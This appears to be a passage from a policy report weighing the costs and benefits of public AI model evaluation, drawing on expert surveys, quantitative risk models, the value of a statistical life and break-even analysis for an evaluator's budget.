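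The measures closest to evaluation were at opposite ends of the ranking. Mandatory audits were among the least promising, along with mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what. The two most promising were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. AISI examines models much as an auditor would, but by invitation, so the ranking doesn't clearly count for or against it. The experts also answered before the AI accidents of 2026, which may have changed what they consider feasible.

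An earlier survey seems to contradict RAND's, but the two used different criteria. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), audits by outsiders before release were among the three measures that stood out from a list of 27. More than 60 percent of the experts agreed that they were effective in each of four areas of risk. Those experts judged whether audits would work and were technically feasible, while RAND's also considered whether forcing companies to accept them was desirable. Audits could be effective, but a proposal to require them could still have little expected benefit if it was unlikely to become law. If audits would cut a risk by 20 percent but the proposal had only a one in ten chance of passing, the expected cut would be 2 percent.

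Neither survey estimated how much any measure would lower the probability of a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) came closer, with a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5 percent if organizations and governments carried on as before, and at 12 percent if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. That is a cut of almost half, but the survey didn't define these efforts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different policies in mind, and some may not have thought of evaluation at all.

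### Multiplying the steps from test to harm

A quantitative risk model breaks the path from a model's abilities to the final harm into steps, gives each a number and multiplies them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, use this method to turn a test score into money. Their example is an AI model that can be tricked into reproducing copyrighted text, on a platform of medium size:

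| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of test attacks that succeed | 0.6% |
| Share of real requests that are attacks of this kind | 1% |
| Chance that a success leads to a legal claim | 0.2% |
| Requests per year | 3.6 million |
| Average loss per claim | $31,591 |

The product is about $13,600 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to $10,000. A platform with a million daily users, or much higher damages per claim, would make it 100 to 1,000 times larger.

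If an evaluator's findings halved the share of attacks that succeed, the company would save about $6,800 a year under the model. This assumes that real attacks succeed as often as those in the test. Yu and colleagues are wary of such assumptions, noting that halving an AI model's score for toxic language doesn't necessarily halve the harm. The estimate also covers only what the company would pay. It was possible because copyright claims are common enough to leave records.

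The nonprofit SaferAI has built more detailed models of nine kinds of cyberattack, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage per successful attack. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, such as getting into the network and taking control of more of it.

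To find out how AI changes these numbers, Murray and colleagues showed nine cybersecurity experts a series of increasingly hard hacking tasks. For each task, the experts estimated every number again, assuming that attackers had an AI model able to complete it. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for each number from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values to produce a range of possible losses.

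Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates for just one kind of attack, ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight kinds, Murray and colleagues used an AI model to simulate five experts. Where they could compare human and simulated experts, the humans sometimes expected AI to increase losses more than ten times as much. One human expert, apparently by mistake, gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure for attacks without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

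These models assume that attackers can use AI without restrictions, so they can give an upper limit on the value of safeguards. If ransomware cost $100 million a year without AI and $300 million with unrestricted AI, perfect safeguards would save at most $200 million a year. An evaluator that improves the safeguards would save part of that, and less if attackers can switch to an AI system with weaker safeguards.

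*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk of biological attacks by individuals or very small groups from six numbers, ranging from how many people have relevant training to how many would die in an epidemic. It estimates that if AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent without new safeguards. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1 percent and 0.6 percent.

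The estimated increase is about sevenfold in Righetti's report, sixfold among the reviewers and four- or fivefold in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. These estimates agree more closely than one might expect, but they are not independent, because the reviewers were responding to Righetti's report and the institute helped run the review.

### How doubt spreads through a product

Righetti's 90 percent range for the risk with AI is 0.15 percent to 13 percent. Ranges this wide are normal when several uncertain numbers are multiplied, as the earlier chain from test to prevented catastrophe can show. In that example, public evaluation prevented 8 catastrophes per million releases, assuming a 1 percent chance that a release is dangerous and a 1 percent chance that a dangerous release ends in catastrophe. Suppose the chance that a dangerous release ends in catastrophe is itself the product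 of a 10 percent chance that someone tries to exploit the danger and a 10 percent chance that they succeed.

That makes three steps without good data. Suppose the true value of each is equally likely to be the assumed one, a tenth of it or ten times as much. There are 27 combinations:

| Catastrophes prevented per million releases | Combinations | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 1 | 4% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 11% |
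| 0.8 | 6 | 22% |
| 8 | 7 | 26% |
| 80 | 6 | 22% |
| 800 | 3 | 11% |
| 8,000 | 1 | 4% |

The highest value is a million times the lowest. Errors in different steps often cancel out, so there is a 70 percent chance that the truth is within a factor of ten of the median estimate. But the average is about 405 per million, roughly 50 times the median, and the highest value alone accounts for almost three quarters of it. Two analysts with identical beliefs could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of 50 if one reports the median and the other the average.

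The table assumes that the three errors are unrelated. If the three values were always all low, all as assumed or all high, the average would be about 2,700 per million. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current risk models assume independence with little justification. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating these connections takes a lot of work, because five numbers form 10 pairs and ten numbers form 45. Adding more steps can therefore make a risk model look more precise while making it less reliable.

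### Disagreement and scoring

Experts disagree about as much as the table suggests they might. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the 77 forecasters put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high.

Estimates for loss of control can be far higher. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a period of very fast AI progress and assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In the model, the chance falls to 8 percent under one plan for much more safety research, which includes testing. Gan says that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes.

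Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. In a year without an epidemic, a forecast of 1.5 percent scores 0.000225, a forecast of 0.3 percent scores 0.000009, and a forecast of zero gets a perfect score. If the true risk were 1.5 percent a year, there would be a 74 percent chance of no epidemic in 20 years, in which case someone who forecast zero every year would have the best record.

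Forecasters can instead demonstrate their accuracy on related questions that can be answered soon. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the results of a randomized trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to making viruses. Among those with access to AI models from mid-2025, 5.2 percent completed all three, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. The median forecasts had been 27 percent for the AI group and 12 percent for the internet-only group. Superforecasters were the most accurate group and the virologists were the least.

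Experts in the earlier survey underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written virology test, while this panel overestimated how much AI would help people in a real laboratory. The 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18 percent, not far from the whole panel's 0.3 percent, but a forecaster who is good at predicting trials may still be wrong about epidemics.

Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median risk estimate fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. The trial lowered this estimate without changing the danger itself, so the drop does not mean that the trial removed 0.1 percentage points of risk.

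### Could an evaluator increase the risk?

Most of these estimates assume that safety measures can only help. They leave out false assurance, which Yu and colleagues also warn about. With the symbols from the earlier chain, the net reduction in risk per release is

p × m × c × [f × a × r − (1 − f) × h]

where h is the proportional increase in the chance of catastrophe after a clean result. In the earlier example, this came to 6 in a million with unrelated blind spots and minus 2 in a million with shared ones. Someone unsure which is true should expect the evaluator to reduce risk overall unless they think shared blind spots are more than 75 percent likely.

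People disagree most about p and c, which are outside the brackets and so affect the size of the evaluator's effect but not whether it is a benefit or a harm. If catastrophe were 100 times more likely, the effect would be 100 times larger. The numbers inside the brackets determine whether the effect is a benefit or a harm, and evaluators and companies can measure most of them with planted flaws and release records. The hardest to measure is h, because measuring it requires knowing how careful people would have been without the clean result.

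### Using the estimates anyway

The same property makes these models useful for choosing between ways to improve an evaluation program. Suppose a government can pay for better tests, which would raise f from 0.5 to 0.6, or for staff who follow up on findings, which would raise a from 0.5 to 0.7. If blind spots are unrelated, the better tests would cut the risk per release by another 2 in a million, and the follow-up staff by another 3.2 in a million. The follow-up staff would remove more risk, by the same ratio, however likely catastrophes are. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about models that disagree on the expected damage but rank the possible measures in the same order.

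This works only when both options address the same danger. A choice between testing for biological risks and testing for cyber risks also depends on how likely each catastrophe is. Models of different dangers may also omit different amounts of risk, because each covers only the scenarios its builders thought of. Jackson and colleagues say that, because of such omissions, many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on the total risk.

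The models can also show which measurement would help most. In the example with three uncertain steps, a study that settled one step would narrow the range from a factor of a million to a factor of 10,000. Active Site's trial was a study of this kind. When Parry and colleagues asked about possible future results, the forecasts of outbreak risk covered a much narrower range after the trial than before it, though the forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then.

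Deciding whether to fund a public evaluator at all is harder, because the likelihood of a catastrophe directly affects the answer. Reporting only the 8 in a million leaves out most of the average benefit, and the 405 alone does not show how much of that benefit depends on a combination with a 4 percent chance of being right. It is better to publish the whole table, with the reasons for each range, so that readers can replace the numbers they disagree with.

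## What is a small reduction in catastrophic risk worth in money?

The earlier examples used $100 billion as a placeholder for the cost of a catastrophe. A better figure would depend mostly on the number of deaths. Governments already put a dollar value on preventing deaths when they decide whether a road barrier or a limit on air pollution is worth its cost.

### The value of a statistical life

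The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. It is not the price a person would put on their own life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Agencies estimate this value either by asking people what they would pay or by looking at what they do, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms or how much extra pay they get for dangerous work (Shulman and Thornley, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*). American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European ones tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Other evidence gives lower values, such as the $3 million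 to $4 million implied by a study of American soldiers' decisions to re-enlist (Martin and Pindyck 2020, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*).

Martin and Pindyck write the value as

VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w)]

where w is a person's wealth, u is how much that wealth is worth if the person lives, v is how much it is worth if the person dies and it passes to others, and p is the chance of death the person already faces. The marks on u′ and v′ mean the worth of one more dollar. The top line is therefore what is lost when the person dies, and the bottom line converts it into dollars.

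### When the risk is not small

The formula is meant for small risks. At $10 million per life, removing a 1-in-a-million risk is worth $10 to each person, which almost anyone could pay. Removing a 10 percent risk would be worth $1 million, which most people don't have.

Martin and Pindyck assume that the value of a statistical life is 7 times a person's lifetime consumption, an average of published estimates. With a common assumption about how much people dislike risk, they find that an event that kills a share q of the population is as bad as everyone losing a fraction 7q / (1 + 7q) of their consumption. This fraction levels off as q rises.

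| Share killed | Equivalent fall, if strictly proportional | Equivalent fall, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.0007% | 0.0007% |
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% |
| 100% | 700% | 87.5% |

Proportional scaling works well up to about 1 percent but gives absurd results long before 100 percent. For example, a study that Martin and Pindyck cite put the value of a statistical life at about $8.4 million but estimated that people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death.

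The same problem arises for a whole country. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion, or about 110 years of US economic output. Americans could never pay that much, so the figure isn't a sensible estimate of what they would give up to escape certain extinction. It can still be used to value a one-in-a-million reduction in risk, because each person would pay at most $10.

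Extinction also differs from ordinary risks because it would leave no heirs, and wage studies can't capture this difference. The term v(w) is included because people ordinarily leave their money to somebody when they die. Someone who accepts a dangerous job for the sake of their children might pay much more to avoid a risk that would kill the children too.

### Jones's case for spending at least 1 percent of GDP

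In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the $10 million figure to a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade or two. Avoiding that risk is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, this amount could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income each year if the spending removed the whole risk. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

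Money won't remove the whole risk, so Jones's model includes a term for how effective the spending is. If the country spends S years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

δ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^S]

where δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share that money can remove at all, and ξ is the fraction of that share that one year's GDP would remove. Jones's baseline sets δ at 1 percent and both φ and ξ at one half. With ten years until the danger arrives, he finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the best share falls to 7.2 percent.

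Nobody knows these values, so Jones also drew 10 million random combinations of them. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was worthwhile in 65 percent of cases, and the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In 33 percent of cases the best amount was zero, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. These estimates exclude the value of future generations. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school.

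However, the March 2025 draft of the paper appears to set ten years of benefits against one year of costs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which at Jones's own value of $10 million per life is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of the cost.

The mistake seems to be in the test for whether to spend anything. Jones multiplies ξ by the number of years and by the value of removing all the removable risk, which is 0.6 years of GDP in the baseline. This gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and anything above 1 favors spending. But spending for ten years costs ten times as much as spending for one, so the 10 should cancel, leaving 0.3. The best amount to spend in the baseline would then be zero. A rough recalculation with this correction suggests that spending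 would be worthwhile in fewer than a fifth of the random draws. Gilson's article gives the same average and the same share of zeros as the draft, so the published results have probably not changed.

The $100,000 figure still holds after this correction, as does the case for spending on measures that work well. In the corrected baseline, the first one-in-a-million cut in risk costs about $9 billion and is worth $3.4 billion to Americans. But the $9 billion comes from an assumed value of ξ, on which Jones has no data. The model also treats all spending as one product, so it can't show whether a small program reduces risk much more per dollar than average spending does.

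### What ordinary benefit-cost rules imply

Shulman and Thornley start instead from specific ways the US government could lower the risk of nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. These include prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, and AI safety research. They estimate that the whole package would cost at most $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

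Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people worldwide. If Americans faced the same odds as everyone else, the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7 percent a year, the benefit is $646 billion, for a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6. With assumptions they find more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the ratio is over 20.

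The weak point in the calculation is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The figure is plausible but rests on judgment, and the cautious version of the calculation would fail if the reduction were below about 0.06 points. AI safety and governance also account for at most $10 billion of the package's cost, so a good benefit-cost ratio for the whole package is weak evidence about the value of the AI part, and weaker still about the value of testing.

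The estimate also depends on the valuation rule. Health agencies often value a year of healthy life rather than a whole life. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley find that the same cut in risk is worth $412 billion, only just more than the package costs. At $50,000, a figure American researchers have often used, it would be worth half that, which is less than the cost. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has used £20,000 to £30,000. Shulman and Thornley consider such thresholds arbitrary and out of date. Other guidance supports higher values. The British Treasury in 2003 and the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2010 both recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths in accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley would apply the same reasoning to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics.

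Their discount rates come from a 2008 article, which gives 2 and 3 percent for the Environmental Protection Agency and 3 and 7 percent for the White House office that reviews regulations. Governments revise both discount rates and the values they place on a life, so an analyst should look up the current figures. The discount rate matters less for AI tests than for most disaster prevention, because a newer model may well replace the tested one within two years, and even at 7 percent a benefit loses only 13 percent of its value in that time.

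### Whose lives count?

A one-in-a-million cut in the risk of human extinction is worth $3.4 billion if we count only American lives. Britain has about a fifth as many people, so at the same value per life, the cut would be worth roughly $700 million to a British government that counted only British lives. Nearly all the people AISI might save live outside Britain, which funds it.

Counting everyone alive raises the value, but how much depends on the moral choice of whether to value all lives equally. Applying $10 million to all 8.2 billion people would give $82 billion. A strict willingness-to-pay calculation would give a much lower figure, because people in poor countries have less money to spend on safety, and it would count a death in Malawi as a smaller loss than a death in Ohio. There is some precedent for counting foreigners, since the Biden administration included harm to them in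 its estimate of the cost of carbon emissions. Even a selfish government may gain from sharing costs with others. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries.

Future people could outweigh everyone else. Jones considers a modest case that counts one future generation the size of today's, whose members each have twice as much to lose as the average American now. That triples the stakes, so the $3.4 billion would become $10.2 billion. Longtermists, who care especially about how the distant future goes, often argue that extinction would prevent trillions of good lives, a view that would justify almost any cost to reduce the risk.

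Shulman and Thornley, who share much of the longtermists' concern, think governments shouldn't reason this way because voters would not accept large cuts in pensions and medical care for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. They suggest that governments count what today's citizens are willing to give for the future. If each American would give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. This is a reasonable rule for a democracy, but the amount depends on how generous present people are rather than on how much future people matter.

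### Can the expected loss be infinite?

All these calculations multiply a probability by a loss to get an expected loss, and the economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some catastrophes the expected loss has no limit. Suppose a $1 trillion disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so its expected loss is $1 billion. If each tenfold increase in size makes a disaster 20 times less likely, the larger disasters add $0.5 billion, $0.25 billion and so on, and the total never passes $2 billion. But if each tenfold increase makes a disaster only five times less likely, they add $2 billion, $4 billion, $8 billion and so on, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians say that a distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme events falls this slowly.

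Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance produces fat tails. We have to use a limited number of observations, none of them a catastrophe, to estimate how widely outcomes vary. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, our uncertainty about its width should make us assign more probability to extreme outcomes. In his model, as falls in consumption get larger, their probability declines more slowly than their harm rises, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem.

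Weitzman had to set a floor under consumption to get a finite answer. He tied it to something like the value of a statistical life for a whole civilization. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, about 0.1 percent. The expected loss rises without limit as the value rises, so the result depends on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

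William Nordhaus, who built some of the best-known economic models of climate change, objected in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) that this result requires not only a fat tail but also harm that becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

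Nordhaus also noticed that the theorem doesn't include policies. A decision should depend on how much a policy changes the expected loss, so the severity of the very worst outcomes adds nothing to the value of a policy that can't prevent them. Weitzman (2011) replied to his critics that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the particulars.

Nordhaus is right that the loss need not be infinite, at least if only living people count. At $10 million per life, the worst possible loss for Americans is the $3.4 quadrillion given earlier. But Weitzman's concern about rare events still applies. If the fat-tailed series above stops at $1 quadrillion, the expected loss is $15 billion, and $8 billion of that comes from the largest disaster, which has an 8 in a million chance of happening. Leaving out that disaster because it is so unlikely would cut the estimate by more than half.

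### Several catastrophes at once

A government that valued each catastrophe separately could also promise more than the country has. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with two disasters, each certain to halve consumption at some future date. People would give up 40 percent of their consumption, both now and at that date, to prevent either one. To prevent both, they would give up 60 percent rather than the combined 80, because each sacrifice makes the next one more painful.

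Suppose preventing each disaster costs 35 percent. Preventing either one passes an ordinary benefit-cost test, since 40 is more than 35. But once people have paid to prevent the first, they would give up only a third of what remains to prevent the second, which is less than it costs. They do best by preventing one and accepting the other. In a rough exercise with seven real dangers, including epidemics, nuclear terrorism and floods, Martin and Pindyck found it was best to prevent only five, although the benefit of preventing each of the seven exceeded its cost.

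The ordinary test still works for a few projects that are small compared with the economy, such as AISI at £66 million a year. It would be unreliable for programs on the scale Jones discusses.

Small programs can still overlap in what they prevent. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10 percent chance that an engineered disease escapes and a 10 percent chance that an escape leads to extinction, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an escape, and early detection would halve the chance that an escape leads to extinction. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but if a government adopts both, the second removes only 0.25. Likewise, an AI evaluator's tests are worth less if DNA companies already screen their orders.

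### Cheaper ways to save lives

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025) is a forum post by Impatient_Longtermist about Jones's paper. One reader of the post objected that some charities save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, which is one two-thousandth of $10 million.

Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The $10 million is what Americans would pay for their own safety, so it shows whether a program is worth more to them than it costs. The $5,000 is an opportunity cost, so it shows what the same money could achieve elsewhere. A program can be worth more to Americans than it costs and still achieve much less than the same money would elsewhere.

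Which figure to use depends on who is paying. A donor who could fund those charities should compare AI evaluation with them. A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk saves 8,200 lives in expectation, counting everyone alive today. At $5,000 per life, the donor should pay no more than $41 million, unless future people also count. A US agency that spends public money on Americans' safety can use the $10 million figure and pay up to $3.4 billion. But if its budget is fixed, it too should ask whether vaccines or safer roads would save more Americans for the same money.

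### One in a million, in dollars

In the table below, the $1 trillion disaster could be a cyberattack that does that much damage, or an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, with each death valued at $10 million. The other row represents roughly the death of everyone in the United States.

| Catastrophe | Cost if it happens | Value of a one-in-a-million reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A $1 trillion disaster | $1 trillion | $1 million |
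| 340 million deaths, at $10 million each | $3.4 quadrillion | $3.4 billion |

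## Can an evaluation budget be justified when the risk reduction is unknown?

Governments often have to decide on a program before anyone can estimate its benefit. Break-even analysis turns the usual calculation around and works out how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. If a program costs C a year and should prevent a disaster that would cost L, it breaks even when it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by

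C / L

A program that costs $10 million a year and aims to prevent a $10 billion disaster has to lower the yearly chance of that disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points to break even. Experts may be able to judge whether the true reduction is above or below that figure even if they can't estimate it. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's 2003 guidance to regulators, recommends this break-even method for benefits that an agency can't quantify.

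### Counterterrorism

The US Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis for many of its rules because it could not estimate how many attacks a rule would prevent. Its analysts estimated the cost of several hypothetical attacks and calculated how often a rule would have to prevent one to justify its cost. For instance, a rule that costs $100 million a year would have to prevent a $1 billion attack every 10 years or a $100 billion attack every 1,000 years.

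The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart used similar arithmetic to argue that the United States was spending far too much on counterterrorism. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they examined the increase in homeland security spending after September 11, 2001, which had reached about $75 billion a year. They assumed, generously, that this extra money removed 45 percent of the risk. If each attack would cost $100 million, roughly the damage they expected from a car bomb like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010, the spending breaks even at

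$75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million) = 1,667 attacks a year

or more than four a day. These are attacks that would have succeeded without any of the security measures.

Mueller and Stewart accused officials of focusing on the worst case and neglecting how unlikely it was. But the size of the attack greatly affects the result. If each attack cost $200 billion, about as much as September 11, the same formula would give less than one attack a year.

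They also applied the method to full-body airport scanners, which they expected to cost $1.2 billion a year. They assumed that a bomb on an airliner would cause $2 billion to $50 billion in losses and that the scanners would remove 5 to 10 percent of the risk. At the midpoints of those ranges, the scanners would be worth their cost only if terrorists attempted at least about 0.6 such attacks a year from American airports, or more than one every two years.

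These thresholds are useful because people can compare them with experience. Security measures deter some attackers, so fewer attacks happen than would without them. Even so, the police would have noticed plots on anything like the scale of four a day. A threshold of one AI catastrophe in thousands of years can't be checked this way, because our experience with AI is too short to contradict it.

### RAND's studies of AI

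RAND researchers have applied this reasoning to AI at least twice. According to RAND, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger's *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025) examines what must be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting or responding to AI disasters to justify the costs. Jackson and Frelinger based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) later explains that the costs of these incidents run from millions of dollars to billions or more, and that even the largest would be well short of a national or global catastrophe.

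*Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026) is a break-even analysis of whether a $10 billion program could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

A simple example (not RAND's) shows why benefits other than safety matter for a program of that size. If the only benefit were a lower chance of a $1 trillion disaster, $10 billion in research would have to reduce that chance by one percentage point over the period in which the research has an effect to break even. But research that makes AI more reliable also makes it more useful. If that were worth $4 billion to users, a reduction of 0.6 percentage points would cover the other $6 billion.

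### An $84 million budget

The same calculation works for a public evaluator. IFP estimates that CAISI, renamed CAISSI according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), would need $84 million a year to do all its tasks. The table shows how often it would have to prevent an incident of each size to cover that cost, if it had no other benefits.

| Cost of the incident | Reduction in yearly chance | How often it must prevent one |
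|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 84 in 100 | Every 14 months |
| $1 billion | 8.4 in 100 | Every 12 years |
| $100 billion | 8.4 in 10,000 | Every 1,200 years |
| $1 trillion | 8.4 in 100,000 | Every 12,000 years |
| $3.4 quadrillion (340 million deaths) | About 1 in 40 million | Every 40 million years |

Thresholds further down the table are easier to meet but harder to check. After keeping records for five years, CAISI could show whether it had probably prevented a few $100 million incidents, but it could never show that it had lowered the chance of 340 million deaths by 1 in 40 million.

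In the earlier example of a chain from test to prevented catastrophe, public testing prevented 8 catastrophes per million releases. If CAISI tested ten releases a year, it would lower the yearly chance of catastrophe by 80 in a million. At $1 trillion per catastrophe, that reduction is worth $80 million a year, just short of the $84 million cost. If CAISI and the companies had the same blind spots, public testing would prevent only 1.6 catastrophes per million releases, worth $16 million a year.

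Both figures leave out false assurance. Including it lowers the $80 million to $60 million and turns the $16 million into a loss of $20 million, and no budget can break even if the evaluator makes catastrophes more likely.

The $84 million also pays for more than testing. The $80 million is a good return if compared with only the $38.3 million that IFP assigns to tests, standards and monitoring AI progress. The rest of the budget would then need its own justification, such as the value of having technical experts in government in an emergency.

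### Which input decides the answer?

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the example in which ten releases a year give a benefit-cost ratio of 0.95. The table does not account for false assurance.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost included | $84 million | $84 million to $38.3 million | 0.95 to 2.1 |
| Releases tested each year | 10 | 5 to 20 | 0.48 to 1.9 |
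| Chance of finding a danger the company missed | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.19 to 1.9 |
| Chance that someone acts on a finding | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.19 to 1.9 |
| Chance that a release is dangerous and would end in catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10 | 0.001 to 950 |
| Cost of a catastrophe | $1 trillion | $100 billion to $3.4 quadrillion | 0.10 to 3,200 |

The answer depends mostly on the last two inputs. The range for the chance of catastrophe comes from the earlier example, in which the estimate for each of three uncertain steps could be ten times too high or too low. Even if an analyst settled on values for these two inputs, the others would still matter when the result was close to break-even, as it is here.

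Changing the cost of a catastrophe without changing its probability is misleading, because larger disasters are normally less likely. The ratio of 3,200 holds only if a dangerous release is as likely to kill 340 million people as to cause $1 trillion in damage. If the larger disaster were 3,400 times less likely, the evaluator's benefit would still be $80 million a year. The threshold of 1 in 40 million is therefore easier to meet than 1 in 12,000 only if the larger disaster is more than 1/3,400 as likely as the smaller one.

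Better estimates of the loss are possible without waiting for a disaster. In the AI Frontiers article *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, through a program that shares the cost of extreme attacks between insurers and the government. Carpenter wants the government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The results would suit break-even analysis because the threshold depends only on the cost of the evaluation program and the loss from the disaster. Insurers would still have little evidence on how likely each AI disaster is, which is needed to judge whether the evaluation program meets the threshold.

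### Almost anything passes if the loss is large enough

A threshold of 1 in 40 million is so low that it's hard to think of a safety program that would clearly fail to meet it. Suppose a government spent $84 million a year on posters asking people to be careful with AI. Nobody could prove that the posters lower the chance of 340 million deaths by less than 1 in 40 million.

If the loss were infinite, there would be no threshold. Howard, in *Apocalyptomania*, objects that if we treat human extinction as infinitely bad, even the slightest chance of it outweighs every other consideration, and no benefit could justify going ahead with AI. Putting a finite value on the lives of people alive today avoids that conclusion, but it doesn't solve the problem with the posters.

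What does help is taking seriously the chance that a program makes things worse. Suppose we think there is a 51 percent chance that the posters lower the risk by 1 in a million, and a 49 percent chance that they raise it by the same amount, perhaps because people assume that the government has the danger under control. The expected reduction is

(0.51 − 0.49) × 1 in a million = 1 in 50 million

which is below the threshold of 1 in 40 million. A program therefore needs evidence that it is more likely to help than to harm, and the posters have almost none.

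The evidence that public evaluation helps is somewhat better. OpenAI and Anthropic fixed real flaws that government testers had reported, and some of those flaws would probably have lasted longer without the reports. But false assurance and accidents during tests could outweigh that benefit, so evaluators still need to measure what their tests miss and run them safely, even if the estimated loss is large.

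### Rival programs pass too

If AI evaluation passes a break-even test because catastrophes are so costly, then DNA screening, wastewater monitoring, better hospital computers and many other programs probably pass it too. A government can't fund everything that passes, so it has to know which program would do the most good with the next dollar.

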